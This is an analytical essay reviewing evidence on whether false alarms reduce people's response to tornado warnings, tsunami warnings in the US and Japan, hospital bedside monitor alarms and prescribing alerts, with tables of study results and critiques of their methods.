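The two surveys also measured action differently. Trainor and colleagues found their largest effect on sheltering. Lim and colleagues asked a single yes-or-no question about alerts, including tornado watches, which only mean that tornadoes are possible. Collecting supplies counted as a yes, so people who no longer take shelter may still have been counted as acting.

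Taking action could easily make people perceive more false alarms, which would explain the odd finding that the two go together. Somebody who shelters every time will remember each wasted trip, while somebody who sleeps through the sirens may not know there was a warning. However, among 640 undergraduates in Nebraska, Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) found that students who perceived a higher FAR were less likely to seek shelter. Perceived FAR seems a poor guide to the effects of false alarms, because it can influence whether people shelter, result from whether they do, or serve as an excuse for not sheltering.

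Lim and colleagues asked people how a false alarm would affect them. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% agreed that they would be more critical of future warnings, and 38% that they would second-guess them. Many respondents must have agreed with both kinds of statement. When people gave reasons for not acting on a past alert, 1,341 said they had not thought the storm was a threat, while only 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. But 868 said a previous experience had shown that they were not in danger, and some of those experiences may have been false alarms.

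| Study | Outcome | Where actual FAR was higher | Where perceived FAR was higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simmons and Sutter | Deaths and injuries | More of both | Not measured |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Stated response to a hypothetical warning | More perceived errors | Less trust, weaker response |
| Trainor and colleagues | Reported action in a recent warning | Less action | No clear difference |
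| Lim and colleagues | Reported action after a past alert | No clear difference | More action |

### How could a ratio that nobody notices change behaviour?

Trainor and colleagues found, puzzlingly, that people acted less where the FAR was higher, even though they didn't seem to know it was higher. Watanabe and her colleagues found a similar gap between actual and perceived false alarms for Japanese flood warnings.

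The wording of the questions may explain part of the puzzle. Both tornado surveys asked how *frequent* false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false. Someone whose county gets two or three tornado warnings a year, nearly all of them false, could reasonably answer "not very". Lim and colleagues' data suggest that people did not take the question to be about a ratio. A person who believes that 39% of warnings are false should also believe that about 61% are accurate, so the two answers should move in opposite directions, but they were almost unrelated. The gap between 39% and 87% is therefore not good evidence that southerners overrate their forecasters.

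People might also change their habits without estimating a false-alarm ratio. A family that has gone to the basement for three false alarms may be slower to go down for the fourth warning. I think this is a plausible response to false alarms in general, but it is harder to see how it could produce differences between counties.

By a standard sample-size calculation, a resident would need to experience about 130 warnings to reliably distinguish a FAR of 75% from one of 85%. At the rate of warnings in the counties Lim and colleagues studied, that would take about 50 years.

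Near misses make the ratio even harder to notice, because even a correct warning looks false to most people who receive it. Until October 2007, the weather service warned whole counties at a time. Sutter and Simmons put the typical tornado-struck county at about 1,000 square miles and the average damage area at 0.3 square miles. Forecasters now warn smaller areas around the storm, but most people in those areas still see no tornado.

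Television may shorten the learning time, because viewers hear about warnings across a whole region and see the damage on the next day's news. Local officials, employers and broadcasters may also respond to a poor warning record on residents' behalf, for example by waiting for confirmation before they sound a siren or send workers to shelter. Such delays would show up in casualty statistics but not in a survey of what households believe. This could reconcile some of the findings, but none of the four studies tested it.

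The remaining possibility is that false alarms are blamed for deaths that had other causes. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in southern Georgia on 22 January 2017. The local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day, yet the survivors had followed the threat closely and tried to respond as it developed. Many of them had no safe place to go. Eleven of the dead were in two mobile home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter.

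The 23 people interviewed all survived, so the interviews may miss people who ignored the warnings and died. But they show how easily an outsider could mistake a lack of shelter for complacency. Between 1985 and 2007, 43% of tornado deaths occurred in mobile homes, which made up less than 8% of American housing in 2000. Simmons and Sutter's follow-up accounted for the share of mobile homes in each county, but not for whether the people living in them had anywhere safe to go.

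### Fewer false alarms, more missed tornadoes

Tornadoes killed 252 people in Alabama on one day in April 2011 and 158 in Joplin, Missouri, the following month. Before researchers had settled whether false warnings cost lives, the National Weather Service's review of Joplin concluded that frequent sirens had left many residents desensitised or complacent. James Spann, a television meteorologist in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings had been false, was sure that the high false-alarm rate had "killed people", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

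Forecasters then became more reluctant to warn. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, followed what happened to detection:

| Share of tornadoes | 2011 | 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning came before the tornado touched down | 70% | 50% |
| Warning came while it was on the ground | 9% | 14% |
| No warning | 21% | 36% |

Over roughly the same period, the FAR fell only slightly, from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor. In *NWS Tornado Warnings*, Kennedy, Brooks and Correia (2019) found that both false alarms and detection declined significantly from 2012 onwards in regional data through 2017.

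Brooks and Correia used signal detection theory to test whether forecasters had become less skilled or just more reluctant to issue warnings. The theory separates the threshold for issuing a warning from skill, which is how well forecasters can tell storms that will produce tornadoes from storms that won't. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes forecasters to miss more tornadoes, whereas greater skill lets them reduce false alarms without missing more. The results after 2012 were consistent with forecasters having the same skill as in the years just before, but using a higher threshold.

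Installing Doppler radar in the 1990s helped the weather service raise the share of tornadoes with a warning from 35% to 60%, while the FAR fell from 79% to 76%. Moving the warning threshold improves one measure but worsens the other. In Brooks and Correia's model, when the FAR is near 75%, reducing it by one point lowers detection by about two points. Detection appears to have fallen by even more per point between 2011 and 2015, although large outbreaks in 2011 raised the earlier detection rate, because forecasters miss fewer tornadoes during such outbreaks.

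Whether the change saved lives depends on which tornadoes forecasters stopped warning about. The decline was steepest for the weakest tornadoes, rated EF0 and EF1 on the enhanced Fujita scale, which rarely kill anyone. Eric Waage, an emergency manager in Minnesota, told The Christian Science Monitor that most of these in his state hit "cornfields and forests". But forecasters also gave less notice of tornadoes of every strength. Warnings issued before touchdown came an average of 15.6 minutes ahead in 2012–2016, compared with 18.8 minutes in earlier years.

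If the whole association that Simmons and Sutter found is causal, cutting the false-alarm ratio by three percentage points would reduce deaths by about 3–6%, or two to four people in a typical year. But some people will have died in tornadoes that forecasters would once have warned of. In 2009, Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and lead times affected casualties about equally, and concluded that the weather service could not save lives by trading one kind of error for the other. The death toll can't show whether the change saved lives overall, because a saving of two to four lives is too small to detect when tornadoes can kill 252 people in Alabama in one day.

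Lim and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the weather service and advised forecasters to issue a warning when they are unsure. That advice is reasonable for a storm that could produce a strong tornado, because the possible loss is large and there is little evidence that one more false alarm does harm. It is less convincing for brief, weak tornadoes, where a warning disrupts thousands of people and protects very few. Forecasters could also state the probability of a tornado in each warning, an approach researchers have tested in experiments.

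The official targets don't encourage forecasters to make this distinction. *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* (Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway, 2024) points out that the targets for detection, false alarms and lead time are the same however intense the tornado is. A forecast office can reduce its FAR by ignoring weak tornadoes, which would lead to few extra deaths, or by waiting longer for proof of strong ones before it warns people, which could lead to many. It is impossible to tell from the FAR alone which the office has done.

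## Do coastal residents ignore tsunami warnings after small waves?

Tsunami forecasters often can't wait for more data, as tornado forecasters can by watching the radar for a few more minutes, because a wave from a nearby earthquake may reach the shore before anyone has measured it. The US National Tsunami Warning Center must issue an alert within five minutes of an earthquake, according to *Anatomy of a tsunami warning* (Owen, 2025). At that point, forecasters know little more than the earthquake's location and magnitude, and working out how the fault moved can take 20 minutes.

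An earthquake's magnitude alone is a poor guide to whether it will cause a tsunami. A tsunami forms when the seabed rises or falls and moves the water above it, so a fault that slips sideways usually produces little or no wave. But the 2018 earthquake at Palu in Indonesia, on a fault of this kind, set off underwater landslides and a disastrous tsunami. Forecasters therefore warn first and correct the warning later. Because large tsunamis are rare, most corrections downgrade the warning.

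Tsunami warnings are especially rare in any one place. In *World tsunami day is an opportunity to improve our tsunami game* (2025), Lori Dengler, a geologist in northern California, estimates that 14 earthquakes in the last century would have triggered warnings on her stretch of coast under rules like today's, or about one every seven years. Eight of the 14 were nearby earthquakes, the kind least likely to cause damage. A resident could easily go decades without seeing a warning come true.

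The clearest measurements of how people respond to the next warning come from northern Japan, where evacuation fell by about a third between a warning in 2006 and one in 2007. Elsewhere, the claim that people learn to ignore warnings after small waves is based mostly on opinion.

### Hawaii's 1986 evacuation

In May 1986, after a large earthquake in the Aleutian Islands, Hawaii evacuated Waikiki and sent all state employees home. The traffic left cars stuck inside the evacuation zones, according to *50 Years of PMEL Tsunami Research and Development* (Bernard, Meinig and colleagues, 2023). The tsunami arrived when predicted but caused no flooding.

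Three published estimates of the cost may well be a single estimate in the dollars of three different years. NOAA, the US agency that runs the warning centres, puts the cost at $40 million, while Bernard and colleagues give $112 million in inflation-adjusted dollars. *The NTHMP Tsunameter Network*, by González, Bernard and colleagues, reports that the state estimated in 1996 that an average false alarm would cost $58.2 million. American consumer prices rose by about 43% between 1986 and 1996 and had nearly tripled by 2023, which would roughly account for the differences.

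Bernard and colleagues also write that the evacuation "led to the loss of credibility for tsunami warnings", but they give no survey or count of evacuees to support this. Bernard had led the laboratory's tsunami research since joining in 1980, and the laboratory received money after the evacuation to prevent further false alarms, so he had a reason to take the problem seriously and perhaps to overstate it. A scientist at the warning centre disputed that it was a false alarm, saying "This was the real thing" in a 1986 news report now on the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's website. The event was a near miss, as the term is used for hurricanes that turn away.

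The laboratory used the money to develop deep-sea tsunami detectors. A sensor on the seabed measures water pressure precisely enough to detect a change of a millimetre in 5,000 metres of water. It sends its readings by sound to a surface buoy, which relays them by satellite. On 17 November 2003, forecasters issued a warning for Alaska 24 minutes after an earthquake. They cancelled it 65 minutes later, shortly after a sensor had recorded a wave of only 2 centimetres in the deep ocean. González and colleagues credit the network with averting evacuations in Alaska and Hawaii.

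Such sensors are most useful for distant coasts, where hours may pass before the wave arrives. In March 2011, forecasters used them to predict flooding in Hawaii six hours ahead. The tsunami flooded every island, and nobody died. Any lasting damage the 1986 evacuation did to the credibility of warnings was not enough to cause deaths 25 years later, although the lack of deaths doesn't show how many people left.

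### Two warnings in Hokkaido

On the evening of 15 November 2006, after a great earthquake off the Kuril Islands, Japan issued a tsunami warning for much of the coast of Hokkaido, its northernmost main island. It issued another on 13 January 2007. Neither tsunami caused any reported damage in Japan, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *The Earthquakes East of the Kuril Islands of 2006 and 2007*. Because the coasts of the same 22 municipalities were under warning twice in two months, the two events are about as close as tsunami research gets to a before-and-after test.

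| Measure | November 2006 | January 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents who went to shelters, where officials advised evacuation | 12.8% | 8.7% |
| Survey respondents who said they evacuated | 46.7% | 31.8% |

The shelter counts come from the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *千島列島を震源とする地震による津波避難の状況と今後の対応について* (2007), a circular to Japan's prefectures. They exclude two small municipalities that issued stronger evacuation orders in November. In those two, 74% of residents went to shelters. No municipality issued such an order in January.

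The agency cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the drop. The second warning came early on a Saturday afternoon, when many people were out at work or shopping. Its figures give the share of the area's residents who reached shelters, so residents who were already away from the coast are counted as if they had ignored the warning. If everyone had been at home in November and a third of residents were out in January, that alone would explain the whole drop.

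The survey figures also fell by about a third, and they are harder to explain in this way because people who went to a relative's house could say so. Residents who stayed home in January said they did so because the 2006 tsunami had not amounted to much, according to the Hyogo Prefectural Board of Education's *「警報の空振り」を「良かった」と思えるように*, teaching material based on an interview with the disaster researcher Toshitaka Katada. This account is second-hand, and people may use a past false alarm as an excuse. Still, a cry-wolf effect is more likely than not here, because two measures of behaviour fell by similar amounts and the residents' explanation is consistent with one.

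### Japan before and during March 2011

In February 2010, an earthquake in Chile prompted a tsunami warning for Japan's entire Pacific coast. The waves that reached Japan were small, and a questionnaire survey by Kanai and Katada (2011) found that few residents had evacuated. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami that killed nearly 20,000 people. Some researchers suspected that earlier warnings had increased the death toll.

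The seismologist Masataka Ando and his colleagues interviewed survivors that spring. Officials had issued 16 tsunami alerts in the previous four years, but the interviewees had experienced only small or negligible waves, according to Live Science. Ando thought this had made people complacent. Perhaps a tenth of the interviewees hadn't expected any tsunami. A report summarised by PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, likewise attributes delays in evacuation to earlier false alarms.

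These interviews show that complacency is a plausible explanation for some delays, but they don't show that the earlier warnings caused those delays. To test that, researchers would need to compare people who had received many false alarms with similar people who had received few. The February 2010 warning covered the whole Pacific coast, so it left no unwarned group there for comparison. Many older residents had another reason to underestimate the danger. Half of those over 55 had lived through the 1960 tsunami from Chile, which killed people in Japan but was much smaller than the one in 2011.

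Most people did not ignore the warning in 2011 either. About 57% of residents in one survey evacuated immediately. They had felt strong shaking, which nobody in Hokkaido had felt in 2006 or 2007. According to PreventionWeb, 96% of people in the flooded areas survived.

The first forecast in 2011 understated the danger, which is a separate problem from false alarms, though people sometimes confuse the two. Forecasters estimated the wave height 3, 28, 44 and 90 minutes after the earthquake, and the early estimates were too low, according to an article by the health reporter Carolyn Crist on a survey of 6,600 residents. The earthquake had cut the power, so many people never received the higher estimates. Somebody behind a tall seawall who heard a low forecast and stayed put may have trusted the forecasters completely, rather than doubting them because of earlier false alarms.

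Even a real disaster can make people less willing to respond to a given forecast. After the February 2010 warning, 60% of people in a survey by Satoko Oki said they would evacuate for a 10-foot tsunami. A month after the 2011 disaster, 31% said so, according to CBS News. The share who knew that a wave of that height was dangerous fell from about 70% to 45%. After weeks of reports of much larger waves, 10 feet may have sounded harmless. These are stated intentions, but the proportional fall is larger than in Hokkaido, and false alarms can hardly explain it.

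### The false alarm off California in December 2024

On 5 December 2024, an earthquake struck off northern California. Forecasters estimated its magnitude at 7.3, which they later revised to 7.0, and issued a tsunami warning covering nearly 5 million people from the San Francisco Bay Area to southern Oregon. They cancelled the warning about an hour later. The fault had slipped sideways, and no destructive tsunami followed.

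Much of the excess came from how the alert system sets warning areas. For an earthquake of magnitude 7.3, the rules call for a warning to coasts within 250 kilometres. But forecasters can start and end a warning only at fixed breakpoints, and the US west coast has just 16 of them in over 1,200 miles. The 250-kilometre limit fell slightly beyond one breakpoint to the south and short of another to the north, so the warning had to extend to the next breakpoint in each direction. This added nearly 200 miles of coast, including the Bay Area. The phone alerts then went to entire counties, so people miles inland received the message "YOU ARE IN DANGER". Owen reports that the alerts reached 5 million people, but the number may be well over that, since Dengler puts the population of the Bay Area alone at 8 million.

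Some people who didn't need to leave drove off anyway and got stuck in traffic, while others stayed. "Some people took it seriously. Many did not," said George Loew, who worked a block from San Francisco Bay and didn't know where to go. False tsunami alarms can't explain his colleagues' indifference, because the area had had no recent ones. A researcher who began observing the Bay Area only after a few false alarms could easily have mistaken the same indifference for a cry-wolf effect.

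Northern California received another warning less than eight months later, after the earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. This time a wave of almost 4 feet reached Crescent City and caused about $1 million in damage. The second warning used the same alarming words, and people's response to it could have helped show whether the December false alarm had made them slower to respond. Dengler describes the alert but doesn't report how many people moved.

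### What graded alerts did in Shingu

The Kamchatka earthquake, on 30 July 2025 in Japan, had a magnitude of 8.8. In Shingu, a city 2,800 kilometres away, residents felt no significant shaking, and the tsunami reached only about half a metre. The alerts rose in steps:

- 08:37: tsunami advisory
- 09:40: tsunami warning
- 10:51: evacuation order

Governments also use graded scales for pandemics and terrorism, so it is useful to know how people respond to each level. *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking* (Hasegawa and Takabatake, 2026) reports a web survey from about three months later. The city invited 2,000 randomly chosen households near the coast, and a local school invited the parents of its 473 students. Of the 339 people who replied, 283 gave valid answers.

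Only 18% had evacuated. Among people who believed they were inside the flood zone on the city's hazard map, 31% left, compared with 11% of those who believed they were outside it. Just over half of the 52 evacuees said the tsunami warning was their main reason for leaving, and another 29% named the advisory or the evacuation order. They left between 08:45 and noon.

So the middle step prompted the most people to leave, and many didn't wait for the order. Only one respondent reported congestion, and Hasegawa and Takabatake credit the steps with spreading out departures and preventing traffic jams. The roads may also have been clear because so few people left. Without a similar city that received a single alert, the survey can't show whether the steps raised or lowered the total number of people who left. It also didn't test the effect of earlier false alarms.

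A later survey points to a drawback of graded warnings, which is that people can treat any level below the highest as a reason to wait. Japan's highest level is the major tsunami warning, which ranks above the tsunami warning. When Japan issued a tsunami warning in April 2026, 78 of the 343 people who stayed in the hazard zone said one reason was that it hadn't reached the top level.

### Late downgrades and the argument in Hawaii

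Shingu's warning stayed in force until 18:30, almost nine hours after officials issued it, according to the timeline in the Cabinet Office's *カムチャツカ半島東方沖を震源とする地震に伴う津波における避難手段・緊急避難場所の課題と対策の方向性* (2025). Many evacuees went home before it was lifted. Asked why, 37% said they thought the tsunami wasn't coming any more, and 13% said that people around them had stopped evacuating. Leaving a warning in place too long may therefore reduce compliance with that same warning.

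In Hawaii, the warning came at 2:43 p.m. local time on 29 July. Sirens sounded hourly across the state, schools and state offices closed early, and traffic stood still. The first waves arrived after 7 p.m. Steven Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaiʻi, reports minimal flooding in harbours on the islands' north sides and no discernible tsunami on the south shores. The highest wave he lists was 5.7 feet, on Maui. Forecasters lowered the warning to an advisory at about 10:38 p.m.

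Businger criticised civil defence officials for sounding sirens everywhere when forecasters had predicted larger waves for harbours facing north and north-west. He also said officials gave no clear update during the event that would have let people go home sooner. He warned that the public may become "inured", and said many people that week had described the episode as crying wolf.

The first complaint is stronger because officials already had the more detailed forecast. Waiting a few hours after the first wave is easier to defend, since later waves can be larger. Civil Beat's *Tsunami Prediction Has Gotten Much Better. Hawaiʻi Just Needs More Data* (2025) reports that officials in Hawaii are still debating whether to narrow warnings so that fewer people have to leave.

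Richard Wiens, an editor at Civil Beat, responded to the general grumbling by writing that "these alerts are not false alarms". In his view, they were expert warnings about a real danger that turned out to be less than the worst case. He recalled the tsunami that killed 173 people in 1946, when Hilo had no warning system. The disagreement is partly about which coast each side means. On the north shores, waves arrived within the forecast range of 3 to 10 feet, so the warning was a hit, though a mild one. For people on the south shores, who also heard the sirens, it was a near miss.

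Neither writer presents any evidence about how people will behave next time. Nor does Interaksyon's *Tsunami warnings are triggering mass evacuations across the Pacific* (2025), in which two researchers state as fact that compliance drops after a false alarm but cite no data. If anything, the evidence from the day itself suggests that the public had not stopped listening to warnings. Hawaii had been through the 1986 evacuation and a false missile alert in 2018, yet its roads filled with people leaving, some of whom had no need to. Part of that traffic was workers and students sent home early, but people fleeing to high ground also contributed to the gridlock.

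### Japan's next warning

Forecasters warned of waves up to 3 metres after an earthquake off north-eastern Japan on 20 April 2026. They issued the first warning at 16:55 and downgraded it at 20:15, and the highest wave measured 0.8 metres, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20*. Many residents of this coast had also seen a warning followed by small waves less than nine months earlier, after the Kamchatka earthquake.

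The Cabinet Office's *令和８年４月20日に発生した岩手県三陸沖を震源とする地震に関する住民調査について* (2026) reports an online survey conducted the month after the April 2026 earthquake off Iwate. Of the 464 respondents who had been inside the mapped flood zone, 26% had evacuated. This is slightly lower than the 31% in Shingu, even though the April earthquake was close enough to feel. But the difference isn't evidence that response fell, because the surveys covered different regions and the gap is small enough to be chance.

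The reasons people gave for staying don't show whether earlier false alarms influenced them, because the list of answers didn't include false alarms. Anyone who stayed home because of the Kamchatka false alarm would have had to choose "other" or a related reason. The most common answers were that the forecast wave was low and that they thought the tsunami wouldn't reach them.

However, disbelief can't have been the only reason people didn't evacuate. Of the 250 people who thought the 3-metre forecast was serious, only 76 evacuated, so most people would still stay even if lost trust were restored.

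When the survey asked people what they thought afterwards, about 34% agreed that they were reluctant to evacuate because only small waves ever come, which is the cry-wolf effect. About 20% didn't want to evacuate at the next warning, while 68% thought they should. That is more than twice the share who had just evacuated, so it probably reflects what people feel they ought to do more than what they will do. The Cabinet Office could check how many actually evacuate by surveying the same 464 people after the next warning.

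## Do hospital staff respond more slowly when most alarms are false?

A resident of the Japanese coast may hear a few tsunami warnings in a decade, while a hospital nurse can hear more than a hundred alarms in a shift. Bedside monitors track a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading goes outside set limits. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) counted 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish emergency departments. In the two busier departments, this came to 17 or 18 per nurse per hour, or about 140 in eight hours.

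Hospitals worry that staff stop reacting to alarms. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor in serious incidents involving alarms. The term usually covers both a loss of trust after false alarms and weariness from the noise. Nurses answer most alarms slowly or not at all, but it is less clear that false alarms cause this. Nurses still respond quickly to the alarms that matter most.

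### Correct alarms that need no action

A *nonactionable alarm* is any hospital alarm that calls for no treatment or intervention, even if the reading was correct. For example, a monitor may sound because a sleeping child's heart rate dips just below the limit and then recovers. An alarm is false in the strict sense only if the reading was wrong, for example because the child kicked a sensor loose.

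Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, avoided the words "true" and "false" because different studies use them differently. They filmed 40 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia, and reviewers then judged each alarm about a patient's condition:

| | Intensive care | General ward |
| --- | --- | --- |
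| Alarms judged | 1,014 | 1,431 |
| Reading was correct | 75.6% | 38.9% |
| Alarm needed action | 12.9% | 1.0% |

The FAR was about 24% in intensive care and 61% on the ward if only wrong readings count as false, and 87% and 99% if every alarm that needed no action counts. The higher figures are probably closer to a nurse's experience, since an alarm that needs no action wastes her trip whether or not the reading was correct.

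### Two video studies in Philadelphia

Bonafide and his colleagues used the same recordings to test whether nonactionable alarms slowed nurses down. They timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the door or window after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. They compared this time with the number of nonactionable alarms the same patient's equipment had given in the previous two hours.

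| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long after 80 or more nonactionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the typical response barely changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. After 80 or more nonactionable alarms, a quarter of the next alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or longer.

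The study had only 36 nurses, too few to adjust for differences between nurses or between patients, and those differences could explain much of the result. A loose sensor can set off one alarm after another, and a nurse who has just checked the child has good reason not to hurry back. Very sick children also set off more alarms and give their nurses more work between alarms. The highest category was meant to capture the top 5% of patients, so it probably reflects only a few children. The researchers excluded one child whose monitors gave 1,430 alarms in five hours.

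The team therefore ran a larger study, published in 2017, using 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses on one general ward. This time they could adjust for many of these differences. The number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer predicted how fast nurses responded, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017).

The type of alarm mattered far more. Nurses took a median of 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* lists other factors associated with faster responses, including having only one patient, having less than a year's experience, and having no family at the child's bedside. McKnight's reported that response times also grew by about 15% with each hour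 of the shift, from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth.

The 2017 study is the better evidence about general wards, because it was larger and adjusted for more factors. But it didn't include intensive care, where the 2015 study had found the steepest slowdown. It also doesn't rule out habituation that builds more slowly. A nurse in her eighth hour has heard far more alarms than a nurse in her second, and a count covering only the last two hours misses most of that difference. The nurse in her eighth hour is also more tired and may have more unfinished work.

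The slower response of experienced nurses also has several possible explanations. HealthDay mentioned "chronic alarm fatigue", which years of useless alarms could well cause. But experienced nurses may also be better at recognising harmless alarms, or may get the more demanding patients. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same nurses from their first weeks on the job, which neither study did.

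### How nurses choose which alarms to answer

On the ward studied in 2017, nurses usually reached the patient within little more than a minute of a lethal-rhythm alarm, which suggests that false alarms had not simply dulled their reactions. The 2015 study recorded five such alarms, and all five were wrong readings. In laboratory experiments, people tend to match their response rate to an alarm's reliability, and nurses who did so would rarely respond to alarms this unreliable. Five alarms are too few to establish a FAR, but the nurses' behaviour is consistent with the cost-loss threshold, because checking takes only a short walk and a child whose heart has stopped may die within minutes.

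Johansson and colleagues found that staff in Sweden also prioritized severe alarms, confirming them after a median of 11 seconds, compared with 132 seconds for less severe ones. They estimated that 100 extra alarms an hour would add about 21 seconds to the typical response time for a less severe alarm and less than one second for a severe one. The monitor records couldn't show which alarms were correct, so this is evidence about the number of alarms rather than the share that were false.

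In interviews, some of the Swedish staff nonetheless described a cry-wolf effect. One nurse mentioned "the boy who cried wolf" and said after so many empty alarms "you think it is nothing when the alarm goes off". Others believed their colleagues still reacted quickly to severe alarms, and the monitor records support this.

Nurses also use information that the monitor doesn't have. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) is a study of nine nurses on a children's ward. When the nurses heard an alarm from outside the room, they decided not to respond 67% of the time. The most common reason was that the situation was reassuring, for example because the medical team was already with the child.

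These judgements seem to be good on average. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in the 2017 study needed action, and nurses answered those in under a minute on average. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia takes this as a sign that nurses are highly skilled at predicting which alarms will be important. That is plausible, but the sickest children may already have had a nurse nearby. An average over 50 alarms would also reveal little about the rare, very long delays that hospitals fear most.

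Other people and devices can make up for a nurse who misjudges an alarm. In *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations*, McLoone, McNamara and Jennings (2023) staged alarms for dangerously low oxygen on children's wards and identified several backups, such as a second notification and colleagues who could see the monitor from outside the room. Parents may be another backup, since the Philadelphia nurses came more slowly when family members were present, perhaps because they expected a parent to call for help. However, according to *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, many nurses in a newborn intensive care unit said they responded faster when family members were present.

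### Computer alerts that doctors override

Doctors also get computer alerts when they prescribe, warning them that two drugs interact or that the patient has an allergy, or reminding them that a vaccine is due. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier review which found that doctors override 49–96% of such alerts. Many overrides are justified, because the doctor knows something about the patient that isn't in the computer.

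Ancker and her colleagues examined almost 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. For the middle half of clinicians, repeats made up about 17% to 35% of reminders, so those at the upper end would accept roughly a third fewer reminders than those at the lower end.

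Repeated alerts served as a proxy for false alarms because nobody could check over a million alerts by hand. The proxy is reasonable but imperfect. Clinicians overrode 88% of later repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Someone who had a good reason to decline a test in March may have the same reason in June, which would lower acceptance of repeats without any loss of trust.

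The analysis also compares different clinicians with each other, so it doesn't show that any clinician responded less as they received more reminders. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were in fact *more* likely to accept reminders, which is hard to explain if alerts simply overload people.

Ancker and her colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders over time and found no general decline in acceptance. Only acceptance of a flu-vaccine reminder peaked early and then fell, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are not many, though, and in an earlier study cited in the paper, doctors' response rate to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

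### Does cutting alarms bring the response back?

Hospitals can reduce how often monitors sound alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, describes an American study in which adjusting the limits for heart and breathing rates cut nonactionable alarms by 43%. Berg, Johnson and Nyberg (2023) report in *Reducing the Frequency of Pulse Oximetry Alarms at a Children's Hospital* that their hospital had fewer alarms after it widened its default oxygen limits. If false alarms had made staff less responsive, staff should respond better after many of those alarms are removed.

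Few studies measure whether hospital staff respond more slowly when most alarms are false. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) evaluated software that prompts nurses to adjust a monitor's limits after repeated alarms. Three kinds of alarm fell by 9–16%, and fewer nurses reported that someone had ignored an important alarm. But the researchers didn't time any responses, and all medium- and high-priority alarms together fell by only 3%. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* reports that a cardiac and transplant unit recorded 64,500 alarms before it changed its settings and 49,319 afterwards, but its full title describes the changes as "insufficient to improve alarm fatigue".

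Response rates can improve even when staff treat each alert as they did before. Ancker and her colleagues cite a hospital where the share of drug alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant ones. If there were 1,000 alerts at first, pharmacists accepted 70 of them. If the hospital then removed 500 alerts that pharmacists had always overridden, they would still accept 70, and the override rate would be exactly 86%. The hospital's improvement could therefore have come entirely from removing alerts.

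Two recent studies did observe nurses' responses. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, followed two Israeli intensive care units that let nurses set the alarm limits themselves, which previously only doctors could do. The results were nearly the reverse of what alarm fatigue would predict:

| | Adult unit, before | Adult unit, after | Children's unit, before | Children's unit, after |
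| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarms per half-hour session | 23 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| Monitor alarms with any staff response | 64% | 45% | 65% | 69% |

In the adult unit, alarms fell by more than half, and the paper's detailed results show that nurses responded to a smaller share of them, although its abstract describes the response rate as unchanged at 50%. In the children's unit, alarms became more frequent, and the response rate rose by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

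These figures are noisy because observers attended only 8 to 13 sessions per unit in each period, and the two periods were more than a year apart. The adult unit's response rate to ventilator alarms rose from 32% to 88%, though the new policy didn't cover ventilators and the second figure is based on only eight alarms. The study is weak evidence against alarm fatigue, but it doesn't show that reducing alarms makes staff respond more often again.

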